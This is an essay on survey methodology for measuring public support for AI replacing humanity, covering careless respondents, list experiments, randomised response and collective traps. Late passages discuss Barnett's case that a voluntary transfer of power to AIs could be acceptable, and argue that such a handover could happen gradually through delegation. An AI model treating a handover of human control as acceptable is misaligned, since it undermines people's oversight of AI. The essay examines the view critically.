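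### Calling the successors happy or wise

In the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, the good future belonged to humans, and extinction destroyed it. A pollster might instead ask whether it would be bad for happy, wise AIs to take humanity's place, which puts the good future after humans have gone. The word "happy" should make replacement seem much less bad to people who care how good the future is, whoever lives in it, but it should make little difference to people who care about a good *human* future. The experiment never offered anyone a good future without humans, so its results fit either possibility.

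A preliminary study gives some reason to expect a modest effect. Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely), the average answer was 4.45, just above the midpoint. If people are lukewarm about adding happy humans, the prospect of adding happy machines may not sway them much.

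Respondents might also not believe the description. Lucius Caviola, who co-wrote the study, discusses a "biological chauvinism" in PRISM's interview *Lucius Caviola*. It leads people to deny consciousness even to a perfect digital copy of a human brain. A respondent who thinks like this can read about happy AIs, picture unfeeling ones, and answer that replacement would be a disaster. A pollster could detect this by asking afterwards whether respondents had imagined that the AIs had feelings.

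Researchers have varied the traits of AIs, though not in a question about who should inherit the Earth. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants made 13 choices between AIs with randomly varied features, each time picking the one that deserved more moral consideration. An AI that made moral judgements "to a great extent" was about 24 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that made none. A human-like body added 16 points compared with no body. So describing AI successors as "wise and good" might win them more sympathy than describing them as "clever". But people can feel that an AI deserves moral consideration without being content for it to take our place. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which Americans were at least as ready to ban sentient AI as to ban AI smarter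 than humans, so the mention of feelings didn't make them more welcoming.

The answers also depend on how humans disappear. The sterility version comes closest to the peaceful dwindling that Shiller defends, although the sterility is involuntary. When nobody was killed, the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad doubled. The American share rose from 19% to 29%, which could be chance. Taking the killing out of a question may therefore lead people to notice what else would be lost. This doesn't show that they think a peaceful end is worse than a violent one, since they were only comparing the sizes of two differences. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of ending directly. People thought a painless extinction was less bad than a painful one, but on average still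 bad.

A fair survey would need several versions of the question. One group would read only that AI replaces humanity, another that the successors are conscious and happy, and a third that humans also dwindle away by choice. If support rose from 3% in the first group to 25% in the last, neither figure would be the true level of support, because some people in the first group would have said no after imagining a massacre, while the last group would have judged only the successionist's ideal case, which may never arise.

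### Worse than the end of humanity?

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 Germans to rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. One six-point scale ran from negative to positive, and the researchers converted it to a range of -100% to +100%. "AI destroys humanity" scored -43.4%, while "AI supervises our private life" and "AI determines warfare" each scored -50.6%. Taken at face value, the respondents saw the destruction of humanity as less negative than AI supervising their private lives.

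The seven-point difference between the two statements could easily be due to chance. Each person rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 230 people rated each one, and ratings in the survey varied widely.

Chance can't explain why the end of humanity scored only -43.4%. If everyone chose one end of the scale or the other, 28% must have chosen the most positive answer. If nobody chose a positive answer, at least four in ten must have chosen the mildest negative one. It is hard to believe that more than a quarter of Germans think the end of humanity would be very good, or that four in ten think it would be only slightly bad.

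Across all 71 statements, Brauner and colleagues found no significant link between how likely people thought something was and how negatively they rated it. In this one case, though, people may still have confused how bad an event would be with how likely it was. They expected AI to supervise their private lives but did not expect it to destroy humanity, and an unlikely disaster may feel less bad.

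A better explanation is that participants answered quickly. Each person gave five ratings to each of 15 statements and also answered questions about personality and background, yet half of them finished in under ten minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. The results on the other scales were equally odd. Participants rated "AI destroys humanity" as less risky than AI writing the news, and as less useless than AI making valuable works of art, which they would hardly have done if they had stopped to think.

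A later paper, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), treats these data as evidence that people judge AI by weighing benefits against risks. Perceived risk and benefit account for about 96% of the variation between the statements' average ratings. But the same result would appear if each phrase gave people a general good or bad feeling that influenced their answers on every scale. Brauner and colleagues themselves describe the ratings as "heuristic evaluations", not careful assessments. The scale seems to measure a quick reaction to a few words, and most people can picture surveillance happening to them, so the -43.4% doesn't show that Germans are relaxed about extinction.

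### Opinions made up on the spot

Many of these ratings may be non-attitudes, which are answers given without a settled opinion. People with no opinion usually base their answer on whatever comes to mind first, such as a film, a news story or the previous question, rather than choosing at random. They would have answered differently if something else had come to mind.

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that questions about AI risk might be collecting "pseudo-opinions" from people who had never considered the subject. Americans have heard much more about AI since then, and Rutgers University found that 59% now say they understand the basics of how it works, up from 50% in late 2024. It also found a gap between how much people know and how much they think they know. Pseudo-opinions are harder to detect when people are confident, because those who believe they understand a subject are less likely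 to choose "not sure".

A pollster can look for non-attitudes by checking whether answers change when the question is put slightly differently. Coleman and colleagues found that 62.7% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be society's "very highest priority". When they asked another group to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The first group didn't have to weigh extinction against other issues, so it was easy to agree.

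Beliefs about the chance of extinction also changed easily. In one experiment, people who had spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to weigh probabilities against consequences gave a median estimate of 5% for this century, compared with 12% among those who had not. Yet the lesson did not change how they ranked extinction against issues such as healthcare and education. The ranking seems to reflect a real attitude, but the percentages look like guesses.

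Replacement is a less familiar subject than extinction, so pollsters who ask about it should publish how many people chose "no opinion". It would also help to ask the same people the same question a month later. If half of those who had called replacement acceptable then called it bad, few of them could have held a settled view.

### The habit of agreeing

People who are unsure or confused tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Survey researchers call this acquiescence bias, and Pew Research Center avoids some agree-or-disagree questions because of it. Suppose 10% of respondents agree with any statement about replacement. Polling the statement "It would be acceptable for a worthy AI to replace humanity" would then add ten points to measured support for replacement, while polling "It would be wrong for any AI to replace humanity" would add ten points to measured opposition.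 Even an honest campaigner on either side could therefore commission a poll that overstates support for their view.

To address the effect of wording, a pollster can give each statement to half the sample and compare the results, or drop the statements and ask people to choose between "good", "acceptable" and "bad".

The order of the answers also affects the results. In a survey of 11,114 Americans in November 2024, Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that 43% said undocumented immigrants should not be allowed to stay legally when that answer was listed first, and 34% when it was listed second. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of seven percentage points. Most Americans have opinions on immigration, so much of this effect probably came from people who weren't really reading.

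### How careless answers create a minority

Many online polls are "opt-in", meaning that people sign up, often for small rewards, instead of being chosen at random. Some respondents click through as fast as they can. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) compared six online sources, using more than 60,000 interviews, and found that about 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in sources were bogus. It also found that these bogus respondents tended to choose positive answers, so their errors don't cancel out.

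Mercer caught many more with trap questions. Ten per cent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media site that did not exist. In all, 18% gave at least one answer that was almost certainly false.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 Americans, yes or no, whether it would be good for a worthy AI to replace humanity. None of them thinks so, but 40 carelessly tick "yes". Those answers alone would lead the pollster to report that 4% of Americans favour replacement, which would be more than ten million adults.

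If 1% of the careful respondents do favour replacement, that adds about ten people. The poll now shows 5% support, and four out of five of the apparent successionists are people who weren't paying attention. In general,

observed support = (1 − *c*) × *s* + *c* × *y*

where *c* is the share of careless respondents, *s* is support among everyone else, and *y* is the share of the careless who tick "yes". With *c* at 4% and *y* at 100%, true support of 50% becomes 52%, which hardly matters. True support of zero becomes 4%. So careless answers do little damage to a finding that 60% of people want a pause, even though YouGov's panel is opt-in, but they can ruin an estimate of a rare opinion.

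Bogus answers can distort the results for small groups even more. Bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be young, perhaps because researchers want young people and this gets them into more surveys. If 200 of the 1,000 respondents say they are under 30, and 30 of the 40 careless ones are among them, the poll will appear to show that 15% of young adults want AI to replace humanity, compared with about 1% of everyone else. Journalists and sociologists could then mistake this gap for a real difference between age groups.

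Opt-in polls can overstate how many people hold an extreme belief. According to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024), a poll by The Economist and YouGov made international news in December 2023 by finding that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew Research Center put the same statement to people it had recruited at random by post, and 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 told Pew they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

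Some people give false answers as a joke or to protest the question. Pew suggests that people offended by a question about the Holocaust may answer to express their annoyance instead of their opinion. A question about whether machines should replace humanity will probably amuse more people than it offends, and those who answer it as a joke will probably say "yes".

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Coleman and colleagues, who asked 251 Americans in 2024 whether it would be good or bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. Two-thirds said bad, 27% said neither and 6.8% said good. An earlier American survey and a Chinese one gave similar results, with 6.5% and 9.1% saying good. The question didn't mention AI, and most people assumed a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, so these answers don't show support for replacement by a worthy successor.

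The 6.8% is 17 people. If 4% of the sample were careless and chose among the three answers at random, they would account for about three of the 17, or ten if they all chose "good". If carelessness were as common as in Mercer's survey, random clicking could produce 15. The American participants came from Prolific, where people may take more care. The Chinese participants came through Lucid, the marketplace that also supplied Mercer's sample, and the researchers removed 59 of the 202 for failing an attention check. Some of the "good" answers are probably sincere, perhaps from people thinking of animals or of an end to human suffering, but it's hard to say how many.

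The 27% who said "neither" are harder to dismiss as careless because there are so many of them. They may include people who think extinction would be no loss if it came gently, people who don't care what happens after their own death, and people with no opinion who took the middle answer. When Schubert and colleagues offered only "bad" and "not bad", 78% of American respondents chose "bad", about ten percentage points more than in either of the later American surveys. The samples differed, but some people seem to call extinction bad only when they have no middle answer to choose.

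Trap questions help screen out careless answers. When Mercer removed everyone who had failed one, the average effect of answer order fell from seven points to three. Recruiting people at random helps more, though even then a result of 2% or 3% in favour of replacement would be hard to tell from zero. A pollster could also ask everyone who ticks "good" to say why in a sentence. Someone who had thought about it might write about conscious minds or the end of suffering. Someone who hadn't might write something irrelevant, like the person who answered "Pizza" when Mercer asked what people would like politicians to know about their lives.

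## Do people hide their real view from pollsters?

Careless answers can make a poll show successionists who don't exist, while lying would hide real ones if people who favoured replacement were too embarrassed to say so. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens with replacement. Researchers have measured concealment on many other subjects, from racism to tax evasion, and their results make it unlikely that a large share of the public secretly favours replacement. A few per cent quite possibly do, and they would be hard to detect with the usual methods.

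### When people have a reason to lie

According to *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020), a person misreports a sensitive view only if four things are true. She has someone in mind who might judge her, such as the interviewer, her husband or her employer. She thinks this person could learn or guess her answer. She thinks she knows which answer the person would prefer. She expects something bad to happen if she gives a different one, even if it is only a moment's embarrassment.

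A respondent can hide a view only if she has one, and many probably have no settled opinion on replacement. Farid would accept a world in which wise and happy machines had taken over from humans, and he very likely believes that most people would be appalled by this view. Whether he lies to a pollster will therefore depend mainly on who might learn his answer and how that could harm him.

In a live telephone interview, a respondent may imagine the interviewer disapproving of his answer, and his family may be listening from the next room. On an anonymous web form he faces nobody, but *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) points out that he still has some reason for caution. The supposedly anonymous worker IDs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, could reveal who someone was. A five-digit postcode, sex and date of birth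 are enough to identify 87% of Americans. Still, few respondents can expect anyone to try to identify them over a question about robots.

If Farid answers a question about human replacement differently by phone than online, the likeliest reason is that he feels more exposed in one than in the other, since his opinion and his beliefs about what others think are the same in both. Bursztyn and colleagues describe an experiment from Norway's 2019 local elections that randomly assigned people to a telephone or web survey. By telephone, 4.2% falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% online. Admitting to not voting in a local election is only mildly shameful, so the gap might be wider for questions about human replacement. Privacy does less to encourage honesty when people are protecting their own opinion of themselves.

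People can also lie in the other direction. Blair and colleagues note that people hide racist views in some circles and flaunt them in others. Someone whose friends all admire AI might exaggerate how relaxed he is about replacement, while someone from a religious family might play it down. If the two kinds of lie were equally common, a poll's total would be right even though many individual answers were false.

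### Hiding an answer in a list

Researchers who suspect concealment often use a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups. People in the first group read, say, four harmless statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. People in the second group do the same with those four plus the sensitive statement. Because the split is random, both groups should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average, so any extra agreement in the second group should come from the sensitive one.

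Suppose 1,000 people read the four harmless statements and agree with 2.00 of them on average. Another 1,000 read the same four plus "It would be acceptable for a worthy AI to replace humanity", and agree with 2.06 on average. The difference is 0.06, so the researchers estimate that 6% accept replacement, though they cannot tell which people do.

Blair and colleagues give an example from Kenya, where researchers asked about vote buying after the 2007 election. The list and the direct question gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician, but the list gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted for someone because of the money. Kenyans were apparently willing to admit that they had received money, but less willing to admit that it had influenced their vote.

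The great weakness of the method is noise. In the replacement example, suppose the standard deviation of the counts is 1, meaning that people's individual totals typically differ from the average by about one statement. The standard error of the difference is then

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045,

and the 95% confidence interval is 6% plus or minus 8.8 points, or roughly −3% to 15%. The result would be consistent with no successionists at all and also with one in every seven people. To bring the margin down to 3 points, the researchers would need about 8,500 people in each group.

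If researchers asked all 2,000 people directly and 6% said yes, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment is typically about 14 times as variable as a direct question to the same number of people. That figure assumes that half the population holds the view, and the disadvantage is greater for rarer views. Researchers who use a list experiment accept much more random error to remove a bias that may be small.

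*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used this method in a May 2023 survey of 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates. A group of 457 read four statements about student life, such as having received a top mark in some subject, and agreed with 1.82 on average. A second group of 467 also read a statement about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT, and agreed with 2.06 on average. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

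The 14-point gap has a standard error of 7, so the true gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 28 points. Students probably did hide cheating, but it is hard to say how much. The results for smaller groups are even noisier. The published differences between groups imply an impossible cheating rate of about minus 10% among newly enrolled women.

A third group read a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The list method put the share who intended to at 21.6% and the direct question put it at 22.5%, so students apparently didn't hide their plans. Fear of punishment may explain why they hid past cheating but not this, because the university punishes cheating, with expulsion for repeat offenders, but can hardly expel a student for a plan. Shame explains it less well, since someone ashamed of having cheated should also be ashamed of planning to. If fear is the reason,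 people may be fairly open about an unpopular opinion on the distant future, which carries no penalty for most of them.

List experiments also depend on people counting properly. Respondents must include the sensitive statement if they agree with it, and its presence must not change how they answer the others. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals their view on the sensitive one, so researchers usually include another that nearly everyone rejects. Some people enter a plausible number without counting.

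Bursztyn and colleagues know of only two studies that have compared list experiments with records of what each respondent had done. Both found the list less accurate than a direct question. Among Ugandan businesses, the list had a false positive rate of about 18% for tax evasion, compared with 5% for the direct question, apparently because the task confused people. In the other study, on voting, some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without doing the task. Like careless answers, such mistakes could easily obscure a view held by 3%.

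### Letting a die decide

Randomised response protects people in a different way. Each respondent rolls a die that the researcher can't see. Anyone who rolls a 1 must say "yes" and anyone who rolls a 6 must say "no". Everyone else answers truthfully. If Farid says "yes", he can claim he rolled a 1.

The researcher can still work out the total. Suppose 20% of respondents say "yes". About 16.7% of them will have rolled a 1, which leaves 3.3% who said "yes" because they meant it. These came from the two-thirds who rolled a number from 2 to 5, so true agreement is 3.3 ÷ 66.7, or 5%. In general,

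true agreement = (share saying "yes" − 1/6) ÷ (2/3).

With 1,000 people, the margin of error in this example is about 3.7 points. That is much smaller than the list experiment's margin with twice as many people, but it assumes that everyone follows the instructions. Someone who opposes human replacement must still say "yes" to it after rolling a 1, and some people will refuse. If one in ten of those who roll a 1 say "no" instead, the share saying "yes" falls from 20% to 18.3%, and the estimate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If nobody actually agreed, the same rate of refusal would produce an estimate of minus 2.5%. Bursztyn and colleagues report that real studies have also produced negative estimates.

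Respondents may not trust the die to protect them, either. In experiments that the same review describes, fewer than 23% of people believed the technique made them completely anonymous, even though more than 79% said they had fully understood the instructions. The procedure may also make a question seem more shameful. Someone who would have answered a plain question about AI without much thought might become wary when the pollster first tells her to roll a die in secret.

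An earlier meta-analysis found that randomised response raised reports of stigmatised behaviour by 11 points on average. Honest admissions raise the total, but so do mistaken "yes" answers from confused people. Bursztyn and colleagues looked only at studies that could check each person's answer against the truth, and found that the technique performed poorly in many of them.

### Asking about other people

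A simpler approach is to ask people what others do or think. A student who won't admit to using AI may still say that her friends use it. If everyone answers this way, the figure for friends could be closer to the truth than the figure people give for themselves.

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, while 90% believed the average student on campus did, according to The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet. The researchers asked a separate group of students to explain the 30-point gap. Some said that admitting to AI use was like admitting you were "lazy" or couldn't do the work alone, and one thought students feared expulsion.

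Alex Imas, an economist and one of the three researchers, thinks the true figure is about 90%. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), he says that when he walks to the back of his classroom, he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops. He accepts that nobody can be certain without a record of what students do on their computers.

His classroom observation also suggests a different explanation. Students may overestimate how many people use ChatGPT, because they can see the laptops too, and a screen with ChatGPT on it is more noticeable than a classmate reading a book. The Hechinger Report points out that students also often overestimate how common heavy drinking, drug use and casual sex are.

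There may be another problem with comparing the two percentages. If 60% of students use AI, then the average student uses it. All 338 students could therefore have told the truth about themselves and correctly described the average student, and the gap would still have been 40 points. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. Students typically thought their peers used AI four or five days a week, while the most common answer about their own use was zero to one day. Shame may well account for part of that difference, but so could being able to see other people's laptops.

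Peer questions would probably work even less well for replacement, because people can't observe each other's views on it the way students can see each other using ChatGPT. A respondent would have to guess, perhaps from a film or a newspaper article about technology billionaires. If most people guessed that 10% of Americans would welcome replacement, their answers would reflect the view's reputation, which could be far from the share who hold it. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group misjudge what the others privately think.

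In a better version described by Bursztyn and colleagues, researchers ask one random group how many people "would say that they agree" with a policy, and another how many "would truly agree". Both groups have to guess, so a general tendency to overestimate should affect them about equally. A large difference between their answers would suggest that respondents think other people are lying. In the studies that used this method, the answers differed little. But the method only measures whether people suspect others of lying, and they can be wrong about that too.

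### How much people usually hide

Nguyen and Goto studied cheating, and Ling and colleagues studied the use of an AI tool, so neither study is much help in estimating how many successionists keep quiet. A student knows whether she used ChatGPT last week, and her university may punish her for it. But she may have no opinion about humanity's future, and few institutions would punish her for having one.

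Blair and colleagues' review is a better guide because it includes opinions. It compares the results of 264 list experiments, on things that researchers expected people to exaggerate or hide, with the results of direct questions. The table gives the average difference for several subjects.

| Subject | Direct answers compared with list | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 14 points higher | 21 |
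| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 8 points lower | 13 |
| Taking part in vote buying | 8 points lower | 19 |
| Having voted | 7 points higher | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | 4 points higher | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | 1 point lower | 12 |
| Prejudice against gay people | 1 point lower | 16 |

The largest average is for authoritarian regimes, where a person who criticises the ruler to a stranger might go to prison. For prejudice there is almost no sign of concealment, and the result for race goes in the opposite direction, though that could be chance. Blair and colleagues say they were "frankly quite surprised". Perhaps a list doesn't offer as much cover as researchers hope. Or perhaps people with despised views don't mind telling a pollster, or don't realise how much others despise those views.

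*Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that across all 196 experiments on things people were likely to understate, direct answers averaged 3.5 points lower than list-experiment estimates. The reviewers say only that they can rule out average biases as large as 10 or 15 points on most subjects, because list experiments are so noisy. The bias could be larger on particular questions.

Polling on democracy may be the closest parallel to polling on replacement, because opposition to democracy is a view about how society should be run that respondents might expect others to condemn. Political scientists have long suspected that many Europeans tell pollsters they value democracy only because it is the socially acceptable answer. In *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias*, Magalhães and Aarslew (2025) looked for signs of this in three ways.

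The first study used data from the European Social Survey, which normally sends interviewers to people's homes. During the pandemic, six of 24 countries had to switch to forms that people filled in alone. If respondents had been hiding doubts about democracy from interviewers, expressed support should have fallen in those six countries compared with the other 18. It didn't clearly fall on any of eight measures, although the rated importance of protecting minority rights came close. The switch did change answers about immigration in the expected direction, so the forms seem to have been private enough for people to answer more frankly on that subject.

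In Britain and Finland, the survey used interviews and private forms at the same time. People who filled in forms gave slightly less support to some democratic principles, as one would expect if they were being more honest. But they were also less willing to accept a strong leader who was above the law, when people hiding authoritarian views from interviewers would have been more willing. Magalhães and Aarslew suspect that people give less positive answers to all sorts of questions when no interviewer is present.

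Finally, they ran a list experiment with 379 people in Portugal on whether the government should be able to ignore court rulings it considers biased. Slightly fewer people agreed by list than when asked directly. A sample that small could easily miss a gap of ten points, so the experiment adds little to the other results. Together, the three results still make it doubtful that many Europeans secretly oppose democracy. But a successionist may feel more alone than someone who wants a strong leader, since well-known political parties support strong leaders.

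Studies that check answers against records find much more lying, at least about conduct. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the businesses that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. In some studies, self-reports of cheating and social security fraud were less than half the true figure. If successionists lied as often as those businesses did, a poll in which 1% supported replacement would mean that nearly 7% really did. But Farid has less reason to lie than a business that could be fined for admitting tax evasion, since he risks at most an awkward silence. Nobody can do the same check for opinions, because there is no record of what people really think.

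These results make it unlikely that a very large share of people hide their support for replacement, but they do less to rule out a small one. If 40% of Americans accepted replacement and only 5% said so, the polls would be wrong by 35 points, ten times the average understatement in the list experiments. Some studies of authoritarian regimes found gaps of more than 40 points, but an American answering a web survey about AI has much less to fear than someone criticising a dictator.

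The reviews found that concealment is usually small, but even a small bias can hide a large share of successionists. Concealment can't bias a poll by more than the share of people who hold the view. If 5% accept replacement and half of them deny it, the poll is wrong by only 2.5 points, yet it misses half of the successionists. A typical bias of 3.5 points would matter little in a poll on slowing down AI, but if 3% openly favoured replacement, the true share would be 6.5%, more than double the poll's figure.

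### How to test it for replacement

Nobody seems to have published a list experiment, randomised-response survey or peer-question study about replacement, or even about human extinction. *Unveiling the Use of AI Tools for Written Assignments among Students* (Bazer, 2025) is a registered plan for list experiments with 600 students in the Philippines, but again on whether they use AI. The closest study on opinions, *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026), used list experiments on three AI models rather than people. All three gave higher counts when the list included the statement that mass surveillance can sometimes be justified. Even if that reflects something hidden in the models, it isn't evidence of what humans think.

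Coleman and colleagues asked Americans directly about human extinction, and 6.8% called it good. Participants answered online, which gave them more privacy than a telephone interview would have, but some may still have hidden their real view.

A new study could first check whether respondents have reason to hide their views, by asking what they think most people would say about replacement and whether they would mind if their friends or employer knew their own answer. If hardly any minded, there would be little reason to spend money on list experiments or dice-based randomised response. Blair and colleagues recommend asking about these beliefs for the same reason.

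The next step would be to compare telephone and web responses. Researchers would recruit people willing to answer either way, randomly assign half to a live telephone interviewer and half to an anonymous web form, and ask everyone the same question. This is much cheaper than a list experiment. With about 750 people in each group, the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 3% support by telephone and 6% online.

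Carelessness could also explain a rise like that, since people may click "yes" without thinking on a web form but pay more attention to a human voice. The study would therefore need trap questions in both groups. It would also miss anyone who would lie both on a web form and to an interviewer, a problem that a list experiment could help with.

The main difficulty with a list is the wording. "It would be acceptable for a worthy AI to replace humanity" is short enough to include, but respondents might imagine people being killed, or think of the AI as a chatbot. A fuller description, in which the machines are conscious and happy and nobody has been killed, would stand out among short statements about coffee and pets. One solution is to make every item a brief description of a possible future and ask respondents how many would be acceptable.

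Nearly everyone should accept one of the harmless futures, such as a world where doctors can cure most cancers, and nearly everyone should reject another, such as a world where all children leave school at the age of six. That way few people would accept all of the futures or none. The other two should appeal to different people, perhaps one where almost everybody lives in huge cities and one where most families have moved back to the countryside. Most respondents would then accept about two, which reduces the noise.

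A third group should read a fifth future that virtually nobody would accept. If this group's average was still higher than that of the people who read four, the researchers would know that a longer list alone raises the count, and could treat the result for replacement with suspicion. Chupilkin ran a similar check on models by adding the statement that the Sun rises in the West. It had no effect, but people are more easily bored, so a longer list may still affect their answers.

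Researchers could also give each person two lists, with replacement on only one of them. This double list experiment roughly halves the variance. Still, if 3% of people supported replacement when asked directly and 6% really did, researchers would need about 17,500 respondents to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, not counting the group that reads the extra future. That is about eight times as many as the Associated Press interviewed for its September poll. If only 4% really did, the required sample would be about nine times as large.

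## Does what people do contradict what they say?

A simpler way to get around dishonest answers is to watch what people do instead. More than a billion people now use AI. ChatGPT alone had 810 million weekly users by November 2025, according to YouGov (2026). In the United States, Rutgers University found that 72% of adults had used a major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024, and that 27% used one every day. If these people really dreaded where AI was heading, presumably more of them would stop using it.

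Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. It assumes that people's choices are better evidence of what they want than their words are. The assumption has some force, because someone who tells a pollster that AI terrifies him gives up nothing by saying so, but he does give up money if he then pays for a chatbot.

### How much people give up for the future

Matthew Barnett, a writer who favours faster AI development, makes a related argument about how much people care whether humanity survives. He says that almost every measure he can think of suggests that people don't care strongly about the distant future. He points to their saving habits, falling birth rates across the world, politicians who argue almost entirely about people already alive, and emissions that keep rising after decades of debate about the climate. People do care about themselves, their families and their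 friends, and Barnett thinks they worry more about things like whether their parents will die than about the fate of the species. He concludes that faster AI would serve most people well if it brought cures sooner, provided the risk was low, as he believes it is.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A couple who stop at one child don't expect humanity to end as a result. A driver who sells her car barely changes the climate, and nobody can do much for people in 2500 by saving more money. In each case, however much someone cared about the future, she would be giving up something she values for almost no effect on it. Barnett also cites Schubert and colleagues, who found that most people don't consider extinction uniquely bad, but most of their participants did once they had read that humanity's future would be very good.

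A moderate version of his claim is probably right. Coleman and colleagues found that Americans ranked extinction behind issues such as healthcare and education. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, a study of Americans and Chinese, suggests a reason. People thought the chance of extinction this century would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the highest priority, and the typical American's own estimate was far lower.

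Even if Barnett is right, people can care little about the distant future without wanting AI to inherit it. A woman who cares only about her family has a strong reason to oppose an AI that might kill them. She may have no opinion on whether humans should dwindle away peacefully three centuries from now. If so, she is one of the many people without a settled view rather than a secret successionist.

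### A trap for a hundred people

Suppose that 100 people can each use an AI product. Using it is worth 10 to the user, but every user also costs everyone, including herself, 1. If *k* other people use it, then someone deciding whether to join them gets

- 10 − (*k* + 1) = 9 − *k* if she uses it, and
- −*k* if she doesn't.

Suppose each of 100 people gains 10 by using a product, and each person's use harms all 100, including the user, by 1. Each person is then better off by 9 if they use it, whatever the others do. So all 100 use it, and each ends up with 10 − 100 = −90. If nobody had used it, each would have had 0. Anyone who gives it up alone goes from −90 to −99. In a vote on banning the product, all 100 would support the ban, and all 100 would keep using the product until the ban took effect.

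Now suppose that each user harms each person by only 0.05. All 100 people still use the product, but each ends up with 5, and nobody would vote for a ban. An observer who saw only that everyone used the product couldn't tell these two cases apart. People would use it if the harm per user were anything below 10, but its existence would leave them all worse off if that harm were above 0.1.

Something similar could be true of AI. One student's subscription makes no noticeable difference to whether a company builds superintelligence, but it may make a large difference to her essay, especially if her classmates are quietly using ChatGPT too. Some people have even less choice. In a Rutgers University survey, 31% of employed Americans said their job required them to use AI.

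Researchers have found the same structure in mathematical models of AI. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, start from the fact that AI models can become less accurate and varied when they train on the output of earlier models. In their model, each person gains by using AI, but widespread use makes the AI worse for everyone. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), every firm gains by automating, yet both workers and owners end up worse off. Firms can't escape through a voluntary agreement because each would gain by breaking it. According to the paper, this danger may never materialise if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough. Both models show how sensible individual choices could lead to a result that few people want, though neither is about extinction.

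The trap is also a problem for Barnett's view of how AI might come to power. He objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least morally neutral, for humans to willingly transfer power to them through legal and economic processes. The 100 people in the example all acted willingly, yet none wanted the result. A handover could happen the same way if every company and government department delegated one more decision to AI because its rivals had. Most Americans don't seem to want this. Most have used AI, but fewer than one in ten told Rutgers University they would let it make the final decision without supervision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

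### Paying to switch off TikTok

Economists have used real money to measure a trap of this kind. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run in 2023 with more than 1,000 American college students, some on TikTok and others on Instagram.

They began by asking users how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as usual. To encourage honest answers, they told students they would later offer a randomly chosen sum to those whose answers implied they would accept it. On average, users wanted $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram.

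The researchers then told students to assume that all the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate in return for payment. The averages fell to $39 and $37, as one would expect, since an app is less useful when fewer friends are on it.

Finally, they asked about deactivating the accounts of every participant at the university, including the student's own, which they said they would do if they could recruit two-thirds of the students there. This time the average user would pay $24 to have TikTok switched off, or $6 for Instagram, rather than needing to be paid. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

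The average TikTok user wanted to be paid $55 to quit the app alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit together. Anyone who looked only at how much these users used the app would have concluded that they were glad it existed.

The students might simply have disliked technology companies, or the sight of other people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers ran the same experiment with navigation apps, and people were glad that those existed. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), by the same economists, reports that only 5% of participants would rather live in a world without navigation apps, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram. The economists also asked users who wanted a platform switched off why they still used it. The most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 40% of these TikTok users and 76% of these Instagram users.

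The exact figures may not apply to other people. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who started the Instagram one, agreed to join the deactivation study. People who were already tired of an app may have been keener to join. And although 60% of TikTok users would have paid for a shared month-long break, only 33% said they would prefer a world without TikTok, which is a much bigger change.

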